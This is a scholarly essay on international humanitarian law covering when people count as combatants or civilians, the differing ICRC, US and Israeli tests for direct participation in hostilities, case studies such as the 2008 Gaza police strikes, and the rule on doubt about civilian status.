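Being liable for military service does not make someone a soldier. In April 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. Men of 25 and 26 could now be called up, but they remained civilians until the army enrolled them, after which Russia could lawfully attack them. Countries differ on whether a call-up order makes a man a member of the armed forces. A man who has received an order but has not reported is not yet under military command in practice, so treating him as a civilian fits Article 43 better.

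The same question applies to reservists on a larger scale. Israel called up about 300,000 of them within days of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A dentist in Haifa with a reserve post in a tank crew, for example, is a civilian until he joins his unit and becomes one again when the army releases him. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats reservists who have gone back to civilian life as civilians.

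In a country with conscription, a rule that allowed attacks on likely future soldiers would cover much of the adult population. Without such a rule, an attacker has to wait until a trained pilot is called up. This is a military disadvantage, because the pilot is worth more to the enemy than a cook in uniform and is easier to hit at home.

Release from service has to be genuine. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols rejects any reading that lets combatants "demobilize" at will and take up arms again when it suits them, a passage the United Nations fact-finding mission on Gaza quoted in 2009. An army could not make its snipers civilians at night by discharging them every evening and re-enlisting them at dawn.

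A state also may not recruit certain people. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that enlisting children under fifteen is a war crime in every kind of armed conflict. Article 51 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to compel protected persons to serve in its forces, yet Russia has conscripted residents of occupied Crimea since 2015. A person conscripted illegally still loses civilian status. Once he is serving in a Russian unit, Ukraine may attack him as a Russian soldier, even if he is a Ukrainian citizen. This is harsh, but an opposing soldier cannot tell which members of a unit were enlisted unlawfully.

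### Police forces and the duty to notify

Police officers are normally civilians, even if they carry rifles. But in some countries the police belong to the military, and other countries move police into the armed forces in wartime. Article 43(3) of Additional Protocol I therefore requires a party that incorporates "a paramilitary or armed law enforcement agency" into its armed forces to notify the other parties to the conflict. A government doesn't have to give notice of a new infantry battalion, because no one would mistake its soldiers for civilians.

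Belgium and France gave notice in advance that their gendarmes belonged to their armed forces. France declared that its armed forces permanently include the national gendarmerie. Belgium declared that its gendarmes would be combatants in an international armed conflict because its own legislation made the Gendarmerie one of the armed forces. It added that the force's main job, even in wartime, was still to keep law and order. Mobile units could support the army, while territorial units only had to gather intelligence and give warnings. Both declarations are reproduced in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

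A domestic statute would thus have made a Belgian gendarme directing traffic in a war a lawful target. Belgium took the Gendarmerie out of the armed forces in 1992 and abolished it in 2001. The old notification is still in the list of declarations, so an enemy who relied on it today would be wrong about Belgian law.

Article 43(3) does not specify what happens if a party incorporates a force without notifying the enemy. Its wording suggests that the incorporation still takes effect, because the duty to notify arises when a party "incorporates" the force, so the incorporation must already have happened. Under the ICRC's customary law study, the status of a force that no formal act has incorporated also depends on the facts, namely whether it takes part in the fighting and meets the general criteria for armed forces. Article 43(3) could instead be read to mean that incorporation has no effect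 on the enemy until the notice arrives. That reading has some appeal, because the enemy would otherwise have to discover for itself that the officers at a checkpoint had become soldiers.

The second reading is better, mainly because the first would reward concealment. A government could send its riot police into battle as a unit, withhold the notice and claim that they were all civilians between engagements. Failure to notify still breaches the Protocol, leaves captured officers to prove that they had a right to fight, and gives the enemy less reason to believe that an ordinary police station has become a barracks.

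### Why a new name is not enough

In March 2014, President Putin described the armed men without insignia who had seized Crimea as local self-defence forces. The following month he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been among them. His description did not change the servicemen's status, because soldiers who act under their army's orders belong to its armed forces, whatever their government calls them.

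A government also cannot turn its whole population into combatants by declaring every citizen a fighter, any more than its enemy can by passing a law. Leaders often make such declarations in wartime, and an enemy may be tempted to take them literally, but a pensioner who has joined no unit remains a civilian whatever her president says. Handing out weapons does not make everyone a combatant either. On the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion, President Zelensky offered weapons to anyone willing to defend Ukraine. Accepting a rifle did not by itself make someone a soldier, and the status of people who stayed at home did not change.

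Domestic law is strong but not conclusive evidence of membership in the armed forces. It is most reliable for regular armies, where enrolment, uniform, pay and command usually go together. When the law does not match the facts, membership should depend on how the group is actually organised and commanded.

### Volunteers and contractors in Ukraine

Ukraine had prepared for volunteers to fight by making the Territorial Defence Forces a branch of its armed forces, under a law on national resistance in force since 1 January 2022. A history teacher who enlisted in one of their brigades that February became a soldier with the same status as a paratrooper.

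The same law provides for volunteer formations of local communities, which are harder to classify. Their members can keep their ordinary jobs and help to guard and patrol their own area. They are not regular soldiers in Ukrainian law, but they are organised and the military commands them, which is enough to bring them within Article 43(1). It is less clear whether Russia may attack a member at her desk on a day when the formation has not called on her. It may if membership alone counts, but not if she resembles a reservist whom the army has sent home. The second answer seems better for someone who serves a few times a month, but much less convincing for someone on duty every night.

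Another statute, adopted on 3 March 2022, let civilians use firearms against the invading forces and shielded them from prosecution for doing so. Ukraine could grant that immunity only in its own courts. If Russian forces captured a resident who had shot at their column from her balcony, they could try her for it unless she had taken part in a *levée en masse*.

The Protocol makes an exception for fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians. Belgium, Canada, Germany and Japan are among the states that limit it to occupied territory and wars of national liberation. Under their reading, a volunteer who fought in ordinary clothes in a town that Russian troops had overrun but did not yet administer would lose prisoner-of-war status, even if he carried his rifle openly. Mačák and Schmitt (2018), in *Enemy-Controlled Battlespace*, argue that the exception should apply wherever the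 enemy controls the area of fighting, which would help such a volunteer.

A party can also enlist foreigners in its armed forces. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that the Protocol sets no nationality requirement for membership. But an enemy that captures them may refuse to accept them as members. In June 2022 a court of the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death, partly for being mercenaries, although all three had served in Ukraine's armed forces. Article 47 of the Protocol excludes members of a party's armed forces from its definition of a mercenary, so Ukraine's decision to enlist them should have ruled out that charge. They escaped execution through a prisoner exchange that September.

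Private contractors, such as caterers in an army kitchen, are usually civilians. Russian law did not provide for private military companies, and on paper the Wagner Group's men worked for a private business. But they fought as assault infantry alongside the Russian army in the battle for Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023, and Putin said in June 2023 that the state had fully financed them. Because they were an organised force fighting on behalf of a party to the war, Ukraine could treat them as part of Russia's armed forces.

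Wagner's brutality did not make its men civilians. If it had, a force could gain immunity from attack by breaking the law of war. In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it. This gave Moscow more control over Wagner but made little difference to whether Ukraine could lawfully attack the group's fighters.

### The Gaza police killed on 27 December 2008

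In the cases so far, the enemy could usually see who was fighting. Israel attacked the Gaza police in the first minutes of an offensive, before any ground fighting had shown whether they were civilians or fighters. On the morning of 27 December 2008, Israeli aircraft bombed the police headquarters in Gaza City and two dozen police stations. Hamas, which had controlled Gaza since June 2007, described the police as a civilian law-enforcement agency, but Israel regarded them as part of Hamas's armed forces.

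The two sides largely agreed on how many police had died. The Gaza authorities counted 248 over the whole offensive, and a study commissioned by the Israeli prime minister counted 240, around 180 of them on 27 December. The United Nations mission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone investigated the police headquarters and five stations, and estimated that 99 police and nine members of the public died there. Seventy-eight of those police had been attending two training courses at the headquarters. According to Crimes of War (2009), the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted 255 police among the civilian dead, whereas Israel listed them as Hamas fighters.

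Both sides also accepted that police with no combat function are not combatants. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs agreed to this rule in *The Operation in Gaza, Factual and Legal Aspects* (2009), but argued that Gaza's police did have a combat function. Hamas had created their predecessor, the Executive Force, in 2006. It drew the force's members largely from its military wing, the al-Qassam Brigades, and armed the force with anti-tank missiles and mortars. In August 2007 the force's leader called its members "resistance fighters". The ministry also cited a plan, reported by an Israeli intelligence centre in April 2008, for internal security personnel to join the Brigades if Israel invaded.

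The ministry's other evidence included a statement by the police spokesman that officers had orders to "fight the enemy" in an invasion. The mission translated the verb as "face", and the spokesman told it that the orders were to distribute food, guide people to safety and keep public order. His explanation was convenient, but he made the original statement on 1 January 2009, five days after the bombing, so the attack cannot have been based on it. The April plan is more relevant because it predates the bombing, but a plan for the police to join the Brigades after an invasion suggests that they had not already joined. On that evidence, they were more like reservists awaiting a call-up than soldiers.

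Israel said that more than nine in ten of the dead "civilian police" were fighters or terrorist activists. The ministry says the study behind this figure examined 245 names and identified 311 such people, which is impossible. The percentage fits a total of 343, which Katz gives in the Jerusalem Post as the number of dead from all of Gaza's security forces. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli institute that published the study's findings, confirms that "Palestinian police" in the study covers every security body. The total also includes 27 people counted as fighters because their units were undergoing infantry training.

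The mission also found that, in 78 of 178 cases, the study had classed a policeman as a member of the Brigades solely because he allegedly belonged to Hamas. It noted that the study relied heavily on armed groups' websites, although such groups often "adopt" the dead as martyrs, and families may accept this in return for money. Even by the study's own count, 34 of the dead policemen had no link to Hamas or any armed group.

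The mission's evidence had weaknesses too. Israel refused to cooperate, so the mission had no access to Israeli intelligence and depended on interviews with Gaza's police commanders, who had an obvious interest in the answer. It accepted that most, if not all, of the police recruited since June 2007 had come from the Executive Force. But it noted that the police chief killed in the bombing was not affiliated with Hamas, and that several station commanders had served since the 1990s. It also distinguished the police from Gaza's National Security force, whose official tasks included defence against foreign aggression and whose members it classed as combatants.

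The mission concluded that there was too little information to find that the police as a whole had become part of the armed forces. It cited Article 43(3) but did not treat the lack of a notification as decisive. It considered individual officers who also belonged to armed groups lawful targets, but said their presence did not change the status of the force. On the published evidence this is the better conclusion, because Israel showed that many policemen probably had ties to the Brigades but not that the police were a military unit.

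The mission's final step is harder to follow. It found that Israel deliberately targeted police who were mostly civilians, but it did not call this a direct attack on civilians. It treated the armed group members among the police as the possible military target, and held that the expected deaths of the other police and of bystanders were disproportionate. That reasoning makes it crucial to know how many of the police belonged to armed groups. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs claims that 81 of the 89 dead at police headquarters were fighters or activists, which would leave eight policemen to count as civilians. If belonging to Hamas is no evidence of belonging to its armed wing, the number of civilians could be many times higher.

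The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza police was incorporated into Hamas military wing* describes an Israeli report, issued after the mission's, that aimed to disprove the mission's finding. The Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, the Israeli centre that had reported the April 2008 plan, read a Hamas minister's November 2010 interview as an admission that operatives had been at the headquarters. If that reading is right, it strengthens the case against some of those who died, but the mission had already allowed for that possibility.

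The argument resumed after October 2023, when Israel again attacked Gaza's police as part of Hamas. In February 2024 David Satterfield, the US humanitarian envoy, said that Israeli strikes had killed police escorting aid, and that the police had then stopped protecting convoys from criminal gangs. He acknowledged that the escorts included Hamas members, but said that others had no direct affiliation with it. On 2 January 2025 an Israeli strike killed Gaza's police chief, Mahmoud Salah, and his aide Hussam Shahwan. Israel accused Shahwan of supplying intelligence to Hamas's military wing for attacks on its troops. An accusation about one man's conduct is easier to test than a claim about a whole force. If true, it could have made Shahwan a lawful target, but it would not have justified attacking officers who only protected aid from looters.

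## When does a person on the enemy's side lose a civilian's protection?

A person on the enemy's side can become a lawful target through his own conduct, as Israel alleged of Shahwan, or through membership of an organisation, as it argued about the Gaza police. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a civilian loses protection through his conduct only "for such time as" he takes a direct part in hostilities, whereas a soldier can be attacked at any time because he belongs to an army.

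Suppose a man buries a mine on Monday night and spends Tuesday mending his roof. If he is a civilian who took a direct part in hostilities, the opposing army may shoot him on Monday night but not on Tuesday. If he belongs to an armed group, and the law treats its members like soldiers, the army may also shoot him on Tuesday.

No treaty defines direct participation, and in wars against armed groups none defines a civilian either. Governments and courts have had to work out which acts count, how long the loss of protection lasts and who belongs to a group. The ICRC, the US Department of Defense and the Israeli Supreme Court have each published an answer, and some people are lawful targets under one answer but not another.

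### The ICRC's three criteria

In 2003 the ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, began consulting military, government and academic lawyers about direct participation. The experts all agreed at their first meeting that the notion needed clarifying, but they remained divided on much else. Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote the ICRC's draft *Interpretive Guidance* (2006) for their fourth meeting and warned that it did not necessarily reflect the majority's opinion. The ICRC's report of that meeting lists "membership", "belonging to" and "combatant function" among the terms discussed.

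The participants still had not agreed on a text after a fifth meeting in 2008. Many asked the ICRC to leave their names out because they did not want to appear to endorse the result. The ICRC published the document in its own name as the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009).

Under the guidance, an act amounts to direct participation only if it meets three criteria together: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

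To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from attack. Military harm can be small and need not involve violence. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's telephones is enough. Refusing to act as an informant is not, because a civilian does not harm an army merely by failing to help it. A sniper who shoots only at civilians meets the threshold without doing any military harm. Cutting off a town's electricity does not meet it unless the cut also affects military operations.

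Direct causation requires the harm to follow in "one causal step". Most of a war economy therefore does not count as direct participation, because arms factories, financiers and recruiters give a party the capacity to do harm, but someone else has to use it. Even an indispensable contribution can be indirect. An army cannot fight without food, but the people who deliver it do not take a direct part in hostilities. A lookout at an ambush does take a direct part, even if he is one of several and the ambush would have succeeded without him. A person who steers an armed drone from another continent also causes harm directly, because distance makes no difference.

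Taken literally, the one-step test would cover only the member of a drone team who releases the missile. The ICRC therefore also counts any act that is an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes the harm. This includes the people who find and mark the target, analyse the data and relay the orders. Under the same test, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is part of the fighting, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The enemy may attack the truck going to the port, because it is a military objective, but must weigh the driver's likely death as harm to a civilian.

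To meet the requirement of belligerent nexus, an act must be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. The test is the purpose of the act, not the state of mind of the person who performs it, so a villager whom rebels force to fight can lose his protection, but a driver who does not know that his van contains a bomb keeps his. Refugees who clog a road and delay an army are not taking part in hostilities, but people who block the same road to help insurgents escape are. A woman who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting her house is defending herself and does not become a target. Crime for profit is a matter for law enforcement, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) applies law enforcement standards in condemning the US strikes on alleged drug boats.

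### Continuous combat function and the return of protection

A civilian's participation includes specific preparations for an attack, the journey there and the journey back. It ends when he separates himself from the operation, for instance by hiding his rifle and going back to work. His protection then returns in full, and he loses it again if he sets out on another attack. Military lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC describes it as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law, because even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next.

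The ICRC does not apply the revolving door to the fighters of an organised armed group. In its view, they are not civilians for as long as they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in the group that involves direct participation in hostilities. Commanders and planners have such a role, and so do recruits the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before their first attack. Political sympathy and family ties are not evidence of membership. The group's fundraisers, recruiters and propagandists remain civilians if they do nothing else for it, as do people who make or smuggle weapons outside any specific operation. The ICRC compares them to contractors who work for a state's army without belonging to it.

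A fighter becomes a civilian again when he gives up the role for good. He does not have to announce it. Moving away and returning to ordinary life is enough, and so is a permanent transfer to a political or administrative job. A commander who takes off his uniform to visit relatives has not given up his role. A former fighter can still face trial for what he did, because protection from attack is separate from criminal liability.

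The guidance also limits the force that soldiers may use against people who are lawful targets. One example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and phones targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if his enemy firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him at no additional risk, and in that case the ICRC thinks they should not kill him.

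### The American test of membership

The United States accepts the principle behind Article 51(3) but denies that the article, as worded, is customary law. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) treats belonging to a hostile armed group as a ground for attack, even when the person is not taking a direct part in hostilities. The manual calls such people "unprivileged belligerents". The enemy may attack them at any time, like soldiers, but they do not have a soldier's right to fight. The manual therefore uses "combatant" more broadly than the treaties do, to include members of armed groups.

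Membership can be formal or functional. An oath, a rank, a uniform or a name on a captured list suggests formal membership. Armed groups usually hide these signs, so the manual also allows weaker evidence, such as access to the group's safe houses or travel along its clandestine routes. A functional member may never have joined, but the group has integrated him. He follows its instructions, fights for it often, or does work that a state would give to its combat, combat support or combat service support troops. Combat service support includes supply, so functional members can include people who never go near the fighting.

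The Pentagon reasons that a group can give any of its members a combat role at any time. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) defends a similar test, based on whether someone performs functions that a member of a state's forces would ordinarily perform. He objects that the ICRC's approach allows people to support an armed group much as soldiers support an army, without a soldier's risk of attack.

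Jenny Maddocks, a former British Army lawyer who teaches at West Point, accepts much of this reasoning but thinks the criteria cover too many people. In *A Living Document*, Maddocks (2024) points out that the manual takes several of its signs of membership from American court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay. A judge who called a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence was deciding whether the government could hold a man, and the power to detain is often wider than the power to kill. Relying on these cases is a serious weakness, because they drew conclusions about al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and a soldier may apply them to a quite different group. Where an armed group governs a province, for example, residents may have little choice but to use its buildings and roads.

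Leaving is also harder under the manual than under the ICRC's guidance. The former member has to show the opposing forces, clearly and affirmatively, that he has left. The manual's examples include joining a reconciliation programme and swearing loyalty to the government. Time spent away from the group counts only if there is other evidence of a break. Maddocks thinks this requirement is unrealistic for someone who still lives under the group's control, and trying to meet it could well be dangerous. It seems reasonable to expect a public break from a well-known commander, but not from a former guard.

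In American practice, an authorised official can make a whole group a target by declaring it hostile in the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Troops can then attack a member without first seeing a hostile act. The decision about a person's status is therefore split between the senior official who chooses the group and the troops and intelligence staff who decide whether that person belongs to it.

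For civilians outside any group, the US Department of Defense lists factors to weigh in deciding whether an act is direct participation in hostilities, and an act need not meet all of them. Relaying information of immediate use in combat generally counts, while buying war bonds, writing opinion columns and working in a munitions factory far from the front generally do not. A civilian who took part once and has stopped for good regains protection, but one with a pattern of participation does not regain it between attacks. The department's main reason is that the "farmer by day, guerilla by night" would otherwise have more protection than a lawful soldier.

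### The Israeli judgment of 2006

In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court decided a petition by the Public Committee against Torture in Israel challenging the policy of killing selected members of Palestinian armed groups. Israel had not joined the Protocol, but the court, in an opinion by its retired president Aharon Barak, accepted all of Article 51(3) as customary law. It declined to recognise a third category between combatants and civilians, and held that members of these groups were civilians because they were not combatants. Israel could therefore attack them only if they took a direct part in hostilities and for such time as they did.

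An army cannot easily fight an organisation whose members all regain a civilian's protection after each attack. Melzer had observed in the ICRC's 2006 draft that lawyers who count more people as civilians are likely to interpret direct participation more widely. The court's reading fits that pattern. It counted as direct participants people who gather intelligence about the army, drive fighters to an attack or service their weapons, at any distance from the battlefield, as well as those who decide on an attack, plan it or send others to carry it out. It excluded people who sell food or medicine to fighters and those who give general support, including money.

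The court read "for such time" broadly as well. A man who has made an armed organisation his "home" and carries out a chain of attacks for it loses his immunity for the whole chain, because the rest between attacks is preparation for the next one. A civilian who took part once, or only sporadically, and then detached himself regains his immunity. The court said that "gray" cases between these two need individual examination. The US Department of Defense quotes this passage in support of its own case-by-case approach.

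Because the targets were civilians, the court attached conditions to killing them:

- The army must have well-founded, carefully verified information about the person's identity and activities.
- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest.
- After the attack there must be a thorough and independent investigation, with compensation in suitable cases for harm to an innocent civilian.
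- The expected harm to bystanders must not be disproportionate.

The court neither approved nor prohibited the policy as a whole, and made the lawfulness of each killing depend on these conditions. A full-time fighter is therefore a lawful target on his day off under all three readings, although only the Israeli court calls him a civilian. Calling him a civilian gave the court a reason to demand an attempt at arrest and an investigation afterwards. Both are much easier in territory the army controls than in the middle of a battle.

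### The critics and Melzer's reply

In 2010, the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques of the ICRC's guidance, by Michael Schmitt, Kenneth Watkin, William Boothby and W. Hays Parks, all of whom had served as military lawyers.

Schmitt and Watkin both thought that the ICRC had defined direct causation too narrowly. Under the ICRC's guidance, planting an improvised bomb causes harm directly, but assembling and storing one in a workshop does not. In a passage that the US Department of Defense quotes, Watkin called this "an artificial division of what is fundamentally a group activity". He pointed out that bombing cells in Iraq worked as combat units, and that the most skilled bomb-builder often trained the others. Schmitt preferred to ask whether an act was an integral part of the hostilities. He also wanted the threshold of harm to include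 acts that strengthen a person's own side, as well as those that weaken the enemy.

Boothby thought it unrealistic to treat a persistent fighter as protected between attacks, since the fighter would probably spend that time checking his equipment and refining his plans. Watkin compared this revolving door of protection to a carnival shooting gallery in which soldiers must wait for their opponent to pop up. Parks attacked the recommendation on the use of force as a police standard that had no place in war, and thought the ICRC had neither the mandate nor the expertise to make it.

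Melzer answered all four in the same journal. He met Watkin's argument from equality with the comparison to contractors. State armies also depend on civilian cooks, drivers and technicians, and the enemy may not target them either, so an armed group's support staff gain no special privilege. In reply to Boothby, he argued that a person who fights persistently for a group will usually have a continuous combat function and so be a target anyway. Where no group is involved, soldiers cannot reliably tell a persistent fighter at rest from a neighbour who has given up fighting. He replied to Parks that the guidance does not require soldiers to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy alive.

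Melzer is more convincing about cooks and about time. For states that have joined the Protocol, the words "for such time as" would mean very little if one attack and the expectation of another were enough to end a civilian's protection. Watkin is more convincing about bomb-makers. Unlike a munitions worker, who fills shells for an army he may never see, a bomb-maker in a small cell usually knows who will plant the device and roughly where. The ICRC's test already covers many such cases, because under it assembling a bomb for a particular attack is direct participation. The remaining dispute is about bomb-makers who build up a stock for attacks that nobody has planned yet.

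Parks had also written in 1989 that a civilian is probably a lawful target if his job is too valuable for the state to draft him. He gave the example of the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The same reasoning would cover skilled munitions workers, whom states often exempt from military service for this reason. Yet the manual that quotes Parks generally rules out direct attacks on them.

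### Six people under the three readings

The table assumes a war between a state and an organised armed group. The bomb-maker, the cook and the fundraiser work for the group and have no other role in it. The Israeli entries for the bomb-maker and the cook are inferences from the court's general statements.

| Person | ICRC | US Department of Defense | Israeli Supreme Court | Where the readings diverge |
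|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-maker | Not a target, unless he makes the bomb for a specific attack | A target at any time, as a functional member | Probably a target | Bombs for future, unplanned attacks |
| Full-time cook | Not a target | A target at any time, if the group has integrated him | Probably not a target | His whole status |
| Ammunition driver at the front | A target during the run; at any time if this is his lasting role | A target during the run; at any time if he is a member or makes repeated runs | A target during the run, and throughout a chain of runs | His days off |
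| Fundraiser | Not a target | Not a target for raising money alone, but a target if he counts as a member | Not a target | Membership without a combat role |
| Farmer who fights at night | A target during each attack; at any time if he has a lasting combat role in the group | A target at any time, once there is a pattern | A target throughout a chain of attacks; unclear if he fights now and then | Daytime, if he fights on his own |
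| Civilian who reports troop positions by phone app | A target while he sends information for an attack | A target while he sends it, and between reports if there is a pattern | A target, unless the army can arrest him | How long it lasts, and the duty to arrest |

The disagreement in the cook's row extends to many other support staff. Take a group with 400 fighters and 600 people who feed, supply and pay them. Under the ICRC's reading, an enemy may attack the 400 at any time, while under the American reading it may be able to attack all 1,000, depending on how far the group has integrated its support staff. The choice of reading also affects proportionality, as it did for the electricians at the ammunition depot. In a strike on the group's commanders, an officer who follows the ICRC must weigh the deaths of nearby kitchen staff, but an officer who counts the staff as members doesn't have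 to.

The American argument is that an armed group's cook should be as open to attack as an army's. But an army cook has enlisted, wears a uniform and has usually had weapons training, so the enemy can identify him and has some reason to expect that he could fight. An armed group's cook may be a local woman who needs the wages. Unless there is evidence that she trains or takes orders as a fighter, she is more like a civilian caterer than an army cook.

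Civilians now commonly use phones to report troops. Ukrainians, for example, have been able to report Russian troops through a government chatbot since March 2022. A message that gives a column's current position for use in a strike is direct participation under all three readings. A message that soldiers slept in the village school last week probably isn't under the ICRC's reading, which excludes intelligence that is not tactical. The Israeli court did not make that distinction. The ICRC's reading also leaves the enemy very little time to respond, because sending a message takes seconds and the sender regains protection when he has finished.

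### A volunteer who leaves the attack to software

Direct causation is harder to judge in cyber operations, because software can make many decisions between a person's act and the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) considers volunteers like those of the IT Army of Ukraine, which posted Russian targets on the messaging service Telegram and had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of the 2022 invasion. One imagined volunteer writes an attack script with the help of a language model and launches it himself against Russian military infrastructure. Another uses an AI agent that proposes each step of an intrusion and carries it out only with the volunteer's approval. Both clearly take a direct part in hostilities.

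A third volunteer tells a system of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves it to run. Over the next hours or days, the system chooses which weaknesses to exploit, writes the code and decides when to attack. Saito and colleagues know of no volunteer who has used such a system in this war, but they consider the technical barrier low.

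Saito and colleagues argue that the ICRC's test does not cover this volunteer. The harm is many steps away from the launch, and the software makes the decisions that produce it. The launch is also not an integral part of a coordinated operation, because that part of the test assumes that other people are involved and that the operation is already defined when the volunteer acts. He is therefore classed with financiers and weapons manufacturers, and Russia may not attack him. They think this result is contrary to the rule's purpose. They distinguish the volunteer from a minelayer, who, before leaving the mine, has settled how it will select its victim.

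The paper makes a good case that "one causal step" is a poor description of remote attacks. In 2010 Schmitt had already criticised the phrase as underspecified. But the volunteer's conduct probably still meets the test. In one of the ICRC's own examples, a civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft takes a direct part even if the target will be chosen only during the flight, so an operation can be concrete enough while important details are still undecided. Saito and colleagues could reply that humans make the later choice in this example. But it would be strange if helping a human attacker counted as direct participation and launching the whole attack alone did not. The better view is that the volunteer carries out the attack himself and the software is his weapon, however many decisions it makes.

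How much the volunteer decided in advance still matters, and Saito and colleagues propose a five-level scale for it. At the first level the person specifies the target, the method and every step. At the fifth the person gives only an objective, and the system also selects the targets. They place the third volunteer at the fifth level, but he named the organisation whose network he wanted to break into. That seems closer to their fourth level, where the person sets the scope and the system picks the machines. They consider cases at that level contestable but manageable. Someone who told the system only to weaken the Russian war effort would be much harder to classify. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies that host AI agents should log the level, but they concede that a volunteer who runs the software on his own computer would leave no such log.

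Their argument about time is stronger. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree whether a person who repeatedly carries out such operations participates continuously or only now and then. For an attack that requires no travel, the ICRC counts only the immediate execution and the specific preparations as participation. The volunteer's part may take ten minutes, while his software goes on attacking for three days. Unless he stays to supervise it, he regains his protection on the first afternoon. The man who buried the mine on Monday has likewise regained his protection by Tuesday. His mine is still dangerous, but shooting him would not disarm it.

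## What must an attacker do when it is unsure whether a person is a civilian?

The man who buried a mine on Monday night was a lawful target while he was doing it, because laying mines is direct participation in hostilities. A drone crew watching him may see only a figure with a spade beside a road, who could also be a farmer clearing a ditch. The crew know the rule, but they can't use it to determine whether he is laying a mine.

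Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I sets out the doubt rule: "In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian ..." The rule matters as much as the definition of a civilian because it settles how an attacker must treat someone when facts are missing, as they often are when fighters don't wear uniforms. Without the rule, an army could accept the definition in full and still kill thousands of civilians by assuming that anyone it cannot identify is an enemy.

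Read literally, the rule covers only doubt about whether a person is a civilian. A strict lawyer could argue that the man with the spade is certainly a civilian and the only doubt is about what he is doing. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation applies the same presumption to conduct, so if there is doubt, he is presumed not to be taking part in hostilities. This is sensible because a mistake about either his status or his conduct would kill him.

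### Why people are "considered" civilians and buildings "presumed" civilian

Article 52(3) of the Protocol contains a similar rule for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. If an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using such an object to support military operations, the object "shall be presumed not to be so used".

The drafters chose the different verbs deliberately. They replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on people to avoid confusion with the presumption in Article 45 that a captured fighter is a prisoner of war. Several delegations also wanted wording that a soldier could easily understand. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, trace the change in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts by specialists in the law of war.

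Nasu and Watts infer that the rule on people is less legalistic than a presumption. They read it as requiring attackers to act honestly on the information they have, and as meant to stop unscrupulous armies from shooting people without first trying to find out who they are. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, makes a similar argument from dictionary definitions in his contribution to the series. He argues that presuming something means believing it is very likely, while considering it so requires less conviction.

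Governments have not attached much importance to the choice of verb. Arthur van Coller, a South African law professor, compares national military manuals in another post in the series. Kenya's manual uses "considered", Spain's "presumed" and Côte d'Ivoire's "treated", while Canada's manuals vary between "presumed" and "considered". Van Coller prefers "treated as" because it tells soldiers how to behave. With any of these verbs, a soldier in doubt must hold fire.

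The drafting history therefore explains the wording, but it does not show that people have weaker protection than buildings. The American delegation argued the opposite at the conference, saying that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to give doubtful objects, "as distinguished from people", the benefit of a presumption.

### The British and French declarations

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough to protect someone. Read literally, the rule would protect a person whenever there was any doubt, and an army fighting an enemy without uniforms could then hardly attack anyone. To address this, Britain and France both declared how they understood the rule when they joined the Protocol.

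Britain, which ratified the Protocol in 1998, declared that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. France, which joined in 2001, set no threshold of doubt but declared that the rule cannot oblige a commander to make a decision that might conflict with that duty. Both declarations require the commander to respect the rest of the Protocol.

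Suppose a convoy is approaching a village and a man on a roof is speaking into a phone. He may be directing an ambush or talking to his sister. A British commander would first ask whether the doubt is substantial, while a French commander could consider the danger to the convoy without asking that first. Troop safety could easily become a reason to set the rule aside in almost every case, since soldiers on the ground are nearly always in some danger. That reason is much weaker when the attacker is planning an air strike for the next day and has no troops nearby.

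Other parties to the Protocol also treat doubt as a matter of degree. Under Norway's manual, which Nasu and Watts cite, an attacker weighs the amount of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Under Australia's, a person whose status is unclear gets "the benefit of the doubt". Denmark's manual has a separate passage on when the presumption does not apply.

### The American reversal of 2023

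The United States rejected the doubt rule for decades. In its report on the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon complained that presuming objects to be civilian shifts the burden of establishing an object's use from the defender, who controls the object and knows how it is being used, to the attacker, who would have to find out. That complaint is reasonable for a warehouse but makes little sense for a farmer, who has no way to prove his occupation to an aircraft.

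In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense said that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" under customary law. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians. But it also said that attackers could not attack civilians on the basis of "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about their status.

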